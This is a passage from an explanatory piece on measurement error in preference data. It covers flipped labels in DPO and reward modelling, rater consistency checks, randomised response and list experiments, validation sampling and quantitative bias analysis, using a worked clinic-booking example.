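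Reversals also occur in real data. Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Parks and colleagues of silica dust and lupus, an autoimmune disease. When the researchers assigned exposure using standard codes for industry and occupation, people exposed to silica appeared to have 0.4 times the risk of others (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.9). When they used detailed lifetime job histories, the estimate was 2.9 times the risk (1.3 to 6.4). Silica looked protective with the first record and harmful with the second, though the detailed histories are not perfect either.

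Differential error can also reverse a true difference in preference. If 80% of distant patients preferred the clinic, their recorded share would be 41%, below the 59% recorded for near patients. Even if all of them preferred it, their recorded share would be only 50%.

VanderWeele and Li derived a bound for judging whether differential error could account for an entire difference between two groups. The bound is the larger of two ratios, one of sensitivities and one of false-positive rates, each dividing the value for the group with the higher recorded share by the value for the other group. Error can account for the whole recorded ratio only if the bound is at least as large as that ratio. In the record, near patients book the clinic 59/32, or 1.84, times as often as distant patients. The ratio of sensitivities is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, so error alone could produce the difference. If the distant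 patients' sensitivity were 0.80, the ratio would be 1.19, and some of the difference would have to be real.

Sometimes knowing the direction of the error, without its size, is enough to tell whether it could reverse a conclusion. VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán extended the result of Weinberg and colleagues to some cases of differential and connected errors, using causal diagrams in which each arrow has a plus or minus sign. The same kind of reasoning applies to the clinic example, where distance reduces clinic bookings for reasons other than preference. If distant patients still booked the clinic more often than near patients, the journey could not explain it, so they would have to prefer the clinic more. In the actual log they book it less often. Either the journey or their preferences could explain that, so the diagram does not show which group prefers the clinic more.

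Bulbulia (2024) makes a related argument about surveys that compare cultures in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*. Researchers often use statistical tests to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in each group. Bulbulia argues that these tests cannot resolve the problem, because they do not show how people's circumstances affect their answers.

### Preference learning that allows for flipped labels

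Machine-learning researchers usually describe wrong preference labels as flips, which record the loser of a comparison as the winner. Much of this work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO calculates a response's reward from how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the starting model. If h is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, the usual penalty is −ln σ(h), which is also used to train reward models.

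Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. Its penalty is

[ −(1 − ε) ln σ(h) + ε ln σ(−h) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The first term is the ordinary penalty, weighted above 1 because of the division by 1 − 2ε. The second subtracts part of the penalty the model would have received for the opposite label. When labels flip at random at rate ε, the contributions of the flipped labels cancel on average, leaving the penalty that correct labels would have given.

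With two options and plenty of data, minimizing this penalty gives an estimated share of (p* − ε) / (1 − 2ε). For the near patients, whose flip rate is 5%, the estimate is (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 60%, which is accurate when the method's assumption holds.

The assumption fails for the pooled log. Among every 100 distant patients, 30 prefer the clinic but book remote, and 2 prefer remote but book the clinic, so the flip rate is 32%. The average flip rate over both groups is 18.5%. Even if the developer knows this figure exactly, the corrected share is (0.455 − 0.185) / 0.63, or 42.9%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 45.5%. The reward gap goes from −0.18 to −0.29.

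This happens with any single flip rate between zero and one half. Such a correction assumes that error has pulled the share towards one half, so it moves the share away from one half. If the errors have carried the share past one half, the correction moves it in the wrong direction. An older variant, conservative DPO, adds a fraction of the reversed penalty instead of subtracting it. It would move the estimate to 47.2%, closer to the truth, but only because it pulls every estimate towards one half. It could never restore the clinic's majority.

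Giving each group its own flip rate makes the pooled estimate worse.

| Correction | Near | Distant | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 32% | 45.5% |
| Robust DPO, 18.5% for everyone | 64.3% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| Robust DPO, 5% for near and 32% for distant patients | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| True share | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Even with the correct overall flip rate for distant patients, 32%, robust DPO estimates that none of them prefers the clinic, because it applies that rate in both directions. The actual rate is 50% for patients who prefer the clinic and 5% for those who prefer remote consultations, and a correction needs both rates.

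*Assessing the robustness of meta-analyses to variability in the frequency and timing* considers how meta-analyses can allow for cases of delirium after surgery that doctors failed to diagnose. According to the paper, applying the same correction to treated and untreated patients can similarly change the overall result, or even reverse its direction, if the share of missed cases differs between the two groups.

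### Flip rates that vary by example

Recent methods drop the single rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of a mistake must depend on what the rater is judging. In their model, people first form a preference that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and outside influences such as distraction then flip some of the labels. If p is the probability that the recorded winner is truly preferred, and ε(x) is the flip probability for that example, the penalty is

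−ln[ (1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x) (1 − p) ]

The method estimates the flip probability ε(x) from the two responses' lengths and from their predictability and current rewards under the language model. Training begins with a warm-up, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. It then alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the language model. An example has no influence when ε(x) is one half. Above one half, training can favour the response that the rater rejected, which never happens in robust DPO with a single flip rate below one half.

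This flexibility would still not be enough for the booking log. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the flip probability does not depend on which one is truly preferred. A true share of 60% can then produce a recorded share anywhere between 40% and 60%. The distant patients' 32% is outside this range, so no flip probability would let the model recover the right answer from their bookings. The features also don't describe the person choosing or the limits on their choice. Adding each patient's distance could help the model identify where errors are common, but not that nearly all of them record a preference for the clinic as a preference for remote appointments.

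*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the error rate vary, and it uses scores for single responses rather than comparisons. Its method, SelectiveRM, matches examples in the data to the reward model's predictions. A match is poor if the texts differ in meaning or the scores disagree. SelectiveRM matches only a set fraction of the data and leaves out the examples that match worst, which it treats as probable errors. It outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks.

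Pan and colleagues also ran an existing tool for finding label errors on five public preference data sets. It flagged 1.4% of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. These figures are hard to interpret as error rates, because the tool may flag a label when the rater made a mistake or when the rater sincerely disagrees with most people.

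Leaving out examples that conflict with similar ones makes sense if errors are scattered and correct labels agree. Among the distant patients, however, most errors go in the same direction. Of every 100, 68 book remote consultations, but 30 of those 68 would prefer the clinic. The other 32 book the clinic, and 30 of them prefer it. A filter that discarded the clinic bookings as inconsistent would therefore remove records that are 94% correct and keep records that are 56% correct.

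## How can constrained choices be detected?

The simplest check on a booking log is whether patients make the same choice twice, but this cannot detect a steady constraint. A distant patient who can never make the journey books remote consultations in both spring and autumn, and so does a nearby patient who likes them. Behaviour alone does not show whether a choice reflects a preference or a constraint. To find out, a health service has to change something or measure something new.

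### What repeated answers reveal

Consistency checks find other errors. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four such checks. A rater with a real preference should give about the same answer when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the two responses swap places. The rater should also take similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

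The team applied the first two checks to public data. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful prompts are. Both use scales that run to 100. In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person in PRISM, the scores were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, the response and the chatbot were exactly the same.

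The researchers used their own judgement to sort the 44 cases, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a view on the content. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no preference to report. One rater, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 seemed to be preferences people had formed on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like carelessness and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

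PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Annotators' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's summary, this filtering also shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but in the analysis that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap. The scale may explain part of the gap, because an annotator who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

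Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass these checks. A rater who always picks the cautious answer for fear of losing work will pass for the same reason. The checks could detect a constraint that comes and goes, such as the lack of a bus outside summer, but not a permanent one.

Filtering out people who choose inconsistently can make the effect of a constraint worse by removing only people who had a choice. Suppose 1,000 distant patients each book twice. Of these, 600 cannot travel and book remote appointments both times. The other 400 can travel, and each books the clinic with a probability of 0.6 on each occasion, so 144 choose the clinic twice, 64 choose remote twice and 192 switch. Clinic visits make up 24% of all bookings, but would make up 60% if everyone could travel. If the health service removes the 192 patients who switched,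 the clinic share falls to 18%.

### Dividing labelling error by source

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, go further and estimate how much labelling error comes from each of several sources. They write the error in annotator i's label for item j on occasion t as

ε = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency to make errors, and σ covers passing circumstances such as fatigue. They estimated the sizes of these parts from 500 items on which four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, although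 the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves, so some of that association is built in.

Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. If a constraint affected every annotator, it would become part of the consensus, and anyone who resisted it would be counted as wrong. If it affected only some annotators, it would look like a personal tendency. In a second analysis, they counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. This measure does not depend on consensus, but an annotator under the same pressure in both rounds would have no reason to reject their earlier labels.

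### Who gets which comparison

The developer wants to know what people would have chosen in other circumstances, and cannot learn this by asking them again in the same circumstances. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal inference problem, where each prompt with its two responses is a treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. If all three conditions introduced earlier hold, a learner can treat the answers of the people who saw a comparison as typical of what everyone would choose.

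No data set contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add two assumptions. A limited set of features, such as length and truthfulness, must determine the rewards, and every combination of those features must have some chance of occurring. To test what happens when some combinations are rare, they took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated.

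When the qualities were uncorrelated, a reward model correctly predicted 69.3% of labels in new comparisons of the same kind and 64.5% in harder comparisons, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on the familiar kind, to 67.6%, but it fell to 57.8% on the harder kind. The correlation in the full data set, UltraFeedback, is 0.63, so the problem is realistic.

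Unconfoundedness is the assumption that the comparison a person faces is unrelated to that person's preferences. It can fail when users rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A model trained on these ratings without data on who the experts are could predict that anyone asking about those topics wants jargon.

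A second experiment simulated this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on different kinds of prompt. Another team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness ratings for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt. They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons each:

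- The base model received the rater's goal as an extra input.
- The two-headed model analysed the text once and then scored it separately for each goal.
- The adversarial model worked like the two-headed one, but training also penalized it if a second network could guess the rater's goal from its analysis of the text.

The table gives their accuracy on comparisons where the goal and the prompt did not match. Guessing would score 50%.

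| Training prompts that matched the rater's goal | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs helped when the training data included some mismatched cases, but not when it included none. On matching comparisons, accuracy rose as the confounding got worse, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the base model, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement.

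Limits on people's choices can confound in the same way. A user who pays by the word might ask only simple questions and pick short answers, and a learner would conclude that short answers suit simple questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomly allocating prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. Users' budgets would then no longer affect which questions they get, but a user who pays by the word would still pick the short answer to any question. They also suggest asking people to explain their choices. An explanation could reveal a missing bus, but a rater trying to please an employer may also give a reason meant to please.

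### Lifting the limit

A more direct test is to remove the limit for some people, chosen at random. Suppose the health service offers free taxis to 200 of 400 distant patients, and 60% of those offered a taxi book the clinic, compared with 24% of the others. Because the offers were random, the two groups have the same preferences on average, so the 36-point difference must come from the taxis, give or take about 9 points of sampling error. By this estimate, at least 36 of every 100 distant patients had been making constrained choices. The number would be higher if the offer also led some people to switch away from the clinic.

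The same design works for cost and social pressure. A chatbot company could give a random group of free users access to its paid model and see whether they choose it. It could also collect answers anonymously from a random half of its raters, and tell them so.

A small effect would be harder to interpret. A taxi covers the fare but not the morning's lost wages, so some patients who want to visit the clinic would still stay at home. Patients who had stopped wanting the clinic after years without it would also turn the taxi down. A large effect could also be misleading if patients took the offer as a hint that the service wanted them to come in. Sending both groups the same letter about both kinds of appointment, with the taxi offer as the only difference, would reduce that risk.

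Sometimes a limit disappears without an experiment. If a new bus route opens, the service can compare the same patients before and after. Suppose the clinic's share of bookings among distant patients rises from 24% to 50%, while among nearby patients it rises from 60% to 64% because a popular doctor has joined the clinic. Subtracting the 4-point rise from the 26-point rise leaves a 22-point rise attributable to the bus. This assumes that the doctor attracted both groups equally. It also assumes that patients did not put off clinic visits until the bus started running, because such delays would exaggerate its effect.

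### Comparisons the limit should not affect

Epidemiologists use negative controls, which are comparisons that the suspected cause should not affect. For example, distance from a clinic should not affect whether a patient prefers a morning or an afternoon remote consultation. If near and distant patients differ on this too, the groups probably differ in some other way, such as age or working hours, which could explain part of the difference in clinic bookings. The choice between telephone and video would be a worse control, because places far from a clinic may also have slow internet.

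*A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* used surveys to compare direct questions with face-saving ones, which make it easier to admit to breaking the rules. In a Canadian survey, the face-saving version raised reported non-compliance by about 10 percentage points for behaviour that the government had prescribed, such as wearing a mask in public. As a negative control, the researchers also asked about activities that the government had not banned, such as taking public transport, which people had less reason to hide. The face-saving version raised reports of these activities by about 3 points on average.

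The face-saving questions also changed the number of possible answers, which could alter the results by itself. If that change caused the smaller, 3-point effect, and affects both kinds of question equally, reduced pressure accounts for about 7 of the 10 points. The true figure could be higher, since some people may also have been embarrassed about taking the bus during a pandemic.

An experiment with anonymous raters could need a similar control, because anonymity might make raters less careful as well as more honest. If anonymity changed their choices between a flattering answer and a frank one, but not between two equally frank answers, carelessness would be a less likely explanation.

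### Asking questions that hide the answer

Raters may not believe a promise of anonymity, so randomised response protects them by making some of their answers random. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its raters have ever marked an answer as better because they thought the company wanted them to. Each of 600 raters privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one say yes, those who roll a six say no, and everyone else tells the truth, so nobody else can tell whether a particular rater's yes came from the die.

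On average, 100 raters say yes because of the die, 100 say no because of it, and 400 answer truthfully. If 240 say yes in total, about 140 of the 400 truthful answers were yes, or 35%. The method deliberately adds misclassification at a known rate, so that sensitivity and specificity are both 5/6. This widens the margin of error to about 6 points, compared with 4 if all 600 raters had answered a direct question honestly. The method fails if people who roll a one refuse to say yes.

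*Nothing but the truth*, a study of sensitive health behaviours, explains the list experiment. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which. One group's list has an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom that statement is true. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* describes a survey that used this method to ask about the 1992–1995 war. Half of the respondents saw a list of three experiences, such as having to leave home, and the other half saw the same three plus sexual violence.

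For the raters, the list might contain four ordinary statements about work, with "I have marked an answer as better because I thought the company wanted it" added for half of the raters. If raters say that an average of 2.1 statements are true of them without the extra statement and 2.4 with it, about 30% have marked an answer as better for that reason. If only 12% admit it when asked directly, about 18% have done it without admitting it. But the counts also vary between people for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement, so the estimate is imprecise. With 500 raters in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 30% is about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 4 points would take roughly 5,000 raters in each group.

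A rater to whom all five statements apply reveals the sensitive one by answering "five". *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review, therefore recommends four ordinary statements, two that people are likely to agree with and two that they are likely to disagree with. It found that list experiments reduced the bias in 52% of the experiments that tried them, which makes them less reliable than face-saving questions, though researchers have used them on a wider range of topics. *Can you repeat the question?* notes that counting also takes effort, because respondents must search their memory and keep a tally, and that evidence on whether the method reduces underreporting is mixed. That study used a double list experiment, in which everyone gets the sensitive statement on one list and serves as a control for another, so everyone's answers contribute to the estimate for the sensitive statement.

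Both methods estimate a share for a group without revealing any person's answer. They can show that pressure is distorting a certain kind of comparison, and roughly by how much, but not which labels are wrong. They are also too costly to repeat for each of the thousands of comparisons in a training set.

### Choosing a better measurement

A validation sample is a subset of cases in which researchers compare the ordinary record with a better measurement. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* uses the term two-phase sampling for designs in which researchers use the cheap measurement on everyone and the expensive one on a subset. For the clinic, the better measurement could be what a patient books when a free taxi is available. For raters, it could be an anonymous judgement with enough paid time to check the facts. The better measurement has to be free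 of the constraint, so a second rater with the same employer and deadline would not provide one.

Better measurements also have faults. Leslie, Kabudula and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Prevalence of over- and under-Reporting in HIV Testing*, linked a survey in rural South Africa to clinic records. The records confirmed only a third of the HIV tests that people reported having in the past year. Some people had overreported, but the clinics had also failed to document some tests, so the researchers had to adjust for those gaps before estimating how many people had really been tested.

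Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, work out how to spend a limited budget for human labels to rank language models as precisely as possible. Their method can also use cheap judgements from an AI system, which it corrects with the human labels. It treats the human labels as the better measurement, so if social pressure had shifted them, the method would estimate the shifted preferences more precisely.

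### Sampling each recorded answer

*Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains that which measures of accuracy are valid depends on whether researchers sample cases by the record, by the truth or at random. The distant patients from the previous section, whose bookings have a sensitivity of 0.50, show why this matters. Among them, 94% of clinic bookings match the patient's preference, but 44% of remote bookings come from patients who prefer the clinic.

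If the health service checked only clinic bookings, it would find few errors and miss the patients who prefer the clinic but booked remotely. Suppose it checks 100 bookings of each kind and finds that about 94 of the clinic patients and 44 of the remote patients prefer the clinic. Calculating sensitivity as 94 / (94 + 44) gives 68%, which is too high because clinic bookings make up half the sample but only 32% of the log. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the log gives the correct sensitivity, (0.32 × 94) / (0.32 × 94 + 0.68 × 44), or 50%.

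A simple random sample needs no weights, but it may contain too few cases of the rarer kind. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of people, so a random sample of 500 would include about 10 patients. If the record identified 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to almost 100%. The problem would be far worse for chatbot messages, since only about one in a thousand gets a heart. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* found that the most efficient designs check extra cases with the less common recorded value.

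### Sampling each group

A validation sample also has to include enough people from every group whose records might differ in accuracy. *Combining self-reported and objectively measured survey data to improve hypertension prevalence estimates* compared what people in Portugal said about their blood pressure in one survey with measurements from another. The self-reports understated hypertension most among men, older people and people with less education, possibly because some of these groups see doctors less often. A validation study of only young women would have overstated the accuracy of self-reports for the population as a whole.

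Goldstein and colleagues estimate accuracy in each group with a single regression. Applied to the clinic, it would be

log odds of booking the clinic = a + b × (prefers it) + c × (lives far away) + d × (both)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. With the previous section's figures, a is −2.94, b is 5.89, c is 0 and d is −2.94. The zero means that specificity is the same in both groups. The negative d lowers sensitivity from 0.95 for near patients to 0.50 for distant ones. Researchers can test whether c and d differ from zero, although a small validation sample may miss a real difference. Goldstein and colleagues therefore consider differential error the most defensible assumption by default.

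Whether the groups need separate treatment also depends on the question. In *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) simulated five ways errors could arise when researchers estimate one overall share. If the validation data were a simple random sample of the target population, researchers could use a single sensitivity and specificity for everyone with little bias, even when accuracy differed between groups. If the validation data had a different mix of people from the target population, researchers had to account for the groups.

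In the clinic example, a random validation sample would give the average sensitivity of 0.725, which is enough to recover the true share of 60% from the 45.5% in the log. But suppose 80% of the patients who agree to take part live near the clinic, compared with half of all patients, perhaps because the interviews take place there. Average sensitivity in the sample is then 0.86, and the corrected share is only 50%, because distance affects who joins the validation sample as well as what the log records. Estimating sensitivity separately for near and distant patients recovers the true 60%.

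Comparing groups requires a separate sensitivity estimate for each group, even when the sample is random. Using the average sensitivity for both groups would give estimates of 80% of near patients and 40% of distant patients preferring the clinic, when the true share is 60% in each.

Separate estimates are less precise when some groups contain few people. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, where the validation study of a rapid HIV test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A single different result would have changed the estimated specificity by three percentage points, more than the 2.4% prevalence they were trying to estimate. A health service that validated 200 bookings, only 20 of them from distant patients, would also get an imprecise estimate for distant patients, the group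 it most needed to understand.

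## How does quantitative bias analysis work?

Quantitative bias analysis is a family of methods for estimating the direction, size and uncertainty of the effect of systematic error on a result. For example, a health service that knows roughly how often its booking log fails to reflect patients' preferences can use that rate to correct results drawn from the log.

Most researchers either ignore measurement error or only mention it. Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, cite a review of 565 medical studies, of which 44% mentioned measurement error. Of those, 70% did so only in the discussion section, and 7% (about 3% of all the studies) investigated or corrected the error. If a report on the clinic only admitted that some bookings may not reflect preferences, readers would not know whether the true share is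 higher or lower than the recorded one, or by how much.

An early alternative came out of the dispute over smoking. A prominent scientist had suggested that a genetic factor might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. As Lash, Fox and colleagues recount in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (2014), Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strong such a factor would have to be. To explain the association between smoking and lung cancer, the factor would need associations at least as large, which was extreme given what was known at the time.

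Bias analysis can also weaken a finding. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked electromagnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia. Combining their results in the usual way gave a relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. A bias analysis produced a much wider range, which included no effect.

Lash and colleagues consider bias analysis unnecessary for a report that only describes its data, but essential for one that recommends action if plausible errors could change the decision. A booking assistant needs bias analysis by that standard, because it acts on its estimates every time it offers an appointment. *A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis* (2021) found that applications in epidemiology were rare but increasing. In 2024, IARC published *Bias Assessment in Case–Control and Cohort Studies for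 Hazard Identification*, a manual edited by Berrington de González, Richardson and Schubauer-Berigan for expert panels that usually have only a study's published figures.

### The steps

For the booking log, an analysis would go as follows:

1. Draw a diagram of what could make the record wrong. One arrow runs from preference to booking, and another from distance to booking.
2. Choose the bias parameters, which are the quantities that describe the error. Here they are the sensitivity and specificity of a booking in each group.
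3. Find values for them in a validation sample, earlier studies or expert judgement.
4. Correct the result with those values.
5. Repeat the correction with other plausible values.
6. Report the range of corrected results, along with the assumptions and the reasons for choosing them.

The diagram helps the analyst decide whether the same error rates can be used for everyone. *Information bias*, the IARC manual's chapter on misclassification, describes a study of mobile phones and brain tumours that compared people's reported phone use with network operators' records. People with and without tumours underestimated their number of calls by about the same proportion, so the diagram needs no arrow from tumour to reported calls. For periods further in the past, though, people with tumours seemed to overestimate their use, while people without tumours did not. This finding is based on few participants,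 but it would justify adding the arrow. In the clinic example, the arrow from distance to booking means that each group needs its own sensitivity.

*Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* says that researchers have plenty of guidance on carrying out a bias analysis but little on working out systematically which assumptions could fail.

A log can also have several faults at once. Some patients who live far away may give up on booking, so the log omits them, while others may book the appointment they like less. Lash and colleagues advise correcting such errors in reverse order, starting with the last to arise. The service would first correct the bookings it has, then allow for the patients who never booked.

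### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The earlier formula for the recorded share p*, in terms of the true share p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp, was

p* = (1 − Sp) + J × p, where J = Se + Sp − 1

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J leaves the true share:

p = (p* + Sp − 1) / J

Subtracting 1 − Sp removes the share of clinic bookings that would appear even if nobody preferred the clinic, and dividing by J scales up what remains. The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

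For near patients the formula gives (0.59 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 60%. For distant patients it gives (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.45, also 60%. The results are very different if the service uses the average sensitivity for both groups.

| Sensitivity used in the correction | Near | Distant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59% | 32% | 27 points |
| Each group's own (0.95 and 0.50) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
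| The average for both (0.725) | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

With a single sensitivity, the formula divides both groups' figures by the same J of 0.675, which widens the false gap from 27 points to 40. Correcting the log this way would give a developer the right estimate for all patients together, but a worse estimate of the difference between the groups than the uncorrected log gives.

Correction also makes an estimate less precise. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share, which in the notation used here is

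[ p*(1 − p*)/n + Se(1 − Se)p²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − p)²/r ] / J²

where n is the number of bookings, and m and r are the numbers of people in the validation sample who do and do not prefer the clinic. Suppose the log holds 1,000 bookings by distant patients and the service validates another 100, of whom 60 prefer the clinic. The recorded 32% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the corrected 60% has one of about 19. A log of a million bookings would reduce the 19 only to 18, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 people who determine the sensitivity.

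The same difficulty affects Edwards and colleagues' HIV example. The recorded prevalence was 5.3%, and correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate's standard error was 3.7 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from zero.

### When nobody knows the sensitivity

A simple bias analysis uses one value for each parameter, as the corrections above do. If the service has no validation sample, it can run a multidimensional analysis, which repeats the correction for many combinations of values. The table shows the corrected clinic share among distant patients, whose recorded share is 32%.

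| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 73% | 77% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 42% | 46% |

With specificity at 0.95, the majority preference changes at a sensitivity of 0.59. Most distant patients prefer the clinic if fewer than 59 of every 100 who prefer it manage to book it, and most prefer remote consultations if more than 59 do. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues call a search for such values a tipping point analysis, and recommend it when little is known about which values are plausible.

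A manager can use the tipping point without knowing the exact sensitivity. Suppose the service is considering closing an outreach clinic because most distant patients seem to prefer remote appointments. The manager must judge whether at least 59% of the distant patients who want to visit a clinic manage to do so. If bus timetables and complaints suggest that the figure is nearer a third, the case for closing is weak. If it could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the manager cannot tell from the log which kind of appointment most distant patients prefer, and the service would do better to pay for a validation sample than to collect more bookings.

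The tipping point also depends on the decision. If the service wants to know what most of its patients prefer, near and distant together, the answer changes only at a sensitivity of 0.725, where the share of distant patients who prefer the clinic falls to 40%. Between 0.59 and 0.725, most distant patients prefer remote consultations but most patients overall prefer the clinic.

### Putting a distribution on the error

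A grid of results doesn't show which combinations are more likely. Probabilistic bias analysis accounts for their likelihood by assigning each parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws a value from each distribution, corrects the result, stores it and starts again, often 100,000 times. Researchers usually report the median of the stored results and the range that contains the middle 95%, called a simulation interval.

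Suppose staff who know the area think the distant patients' sensitivity is most likely 0.50 and certainly between 0.35 and 0.70. A triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to its peak and then falls in a straight line, can represent this view. With specificity fixed at 0.95, the corrected clinic share has a median of 58% and a simulation interval from 44% to 80%. The clinic has a majority in 83% of the draws. Adding the random error from 1,000 bookings would widen the interval by only about one percentage point at each end.

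The results also depend on the shape of the distribution. If staff thought every value between 0.35 and 0.70 equally likely, the clinic would have a majority in 69% of the draws instead of 83%, and the interval would run from 42% to 87%.

IARC applies all three kinds of analysis to a study of opium and head and neck cancer in Iran. In the raw data, the odds of opium use were 5.33 times as high among cancer patients as among the comparison group, a figure called the odds ratio. A separate study checked self-reported opioid use against urine tests and found a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 83% among hospital patients, and 68% and 93% among healthy people.

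A simple analysis with these four values raises the odds ratio to 7.19. The multidimensional analysis uses the ends of the four values' confidence intervals and gives odds ratios from 1.87 to 1,329. The largest odds ratios all come from assuming a specificity of 87% in the comparison group. About 13% of that group said they used opium, and at that specificity nearly all of those reports would be false, leaving at most seven real users among 3,065 people. The probabilistic analysis gives a median odds ratio of 8.66, with an interval from 4.13 to 38.9. Misreporting is therefore unlikely to have created the association, but the size of the association is very uncertain. These calculations also don't adjust for other differences between the groups. Adjusting for those differences lowers the uncorrected odds ratio to 3.76.

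The draws for different groups should sometimes be correlated. Lash and colleagues point out that when two groups answer the same questionnaire, a high sensitivity in one usually means a high sensitivity in the other. Independent draws produce unlikely combinations, and the results can be more misleading than the uncorrected figures. Near and distant patients use the same booking screen, so their rates of mistaken clicks should be correlated. Their sensitivities are less correlated, because only the distant patients have to make the journey.

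### Correcting with predictive values

Sensitivity starts from what people prefer and asks what the log recorded. Predictive values start from the record. The positive predictive value is the share of clinic bookings that come from patients who prefer the clinic, and the negative predictive value is the share of remote bookings that come from patients who prefer remote consultations. For distant patients they are 94% and 56%. The corrected share is then

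p = p* × PPV + (1 − p*) × (1 − NPV) = 0.32 × 0.94 + 0.68 × 0.44 = 0.60

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this formula cannot give an answer below 0% or above 100%, because it adds up shares of real groups. If the service assumed a sensitivity of 0.30 for distant patients, for example, the Rogan–Gladen formula would put the share of them who prefer the clinic at 108%.

However, predictive values depend on how common the preference is, so values estimated in one region may not apply in another. Suppose only 30% of distant patients in another region prefer the clinic, and bookings there have the same sensitivity and specificity. The clinic's share of these patients' logged bookings would be 18.5%. Correcting that share with the first region's predictive values would give 53%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the right answer, 30%.

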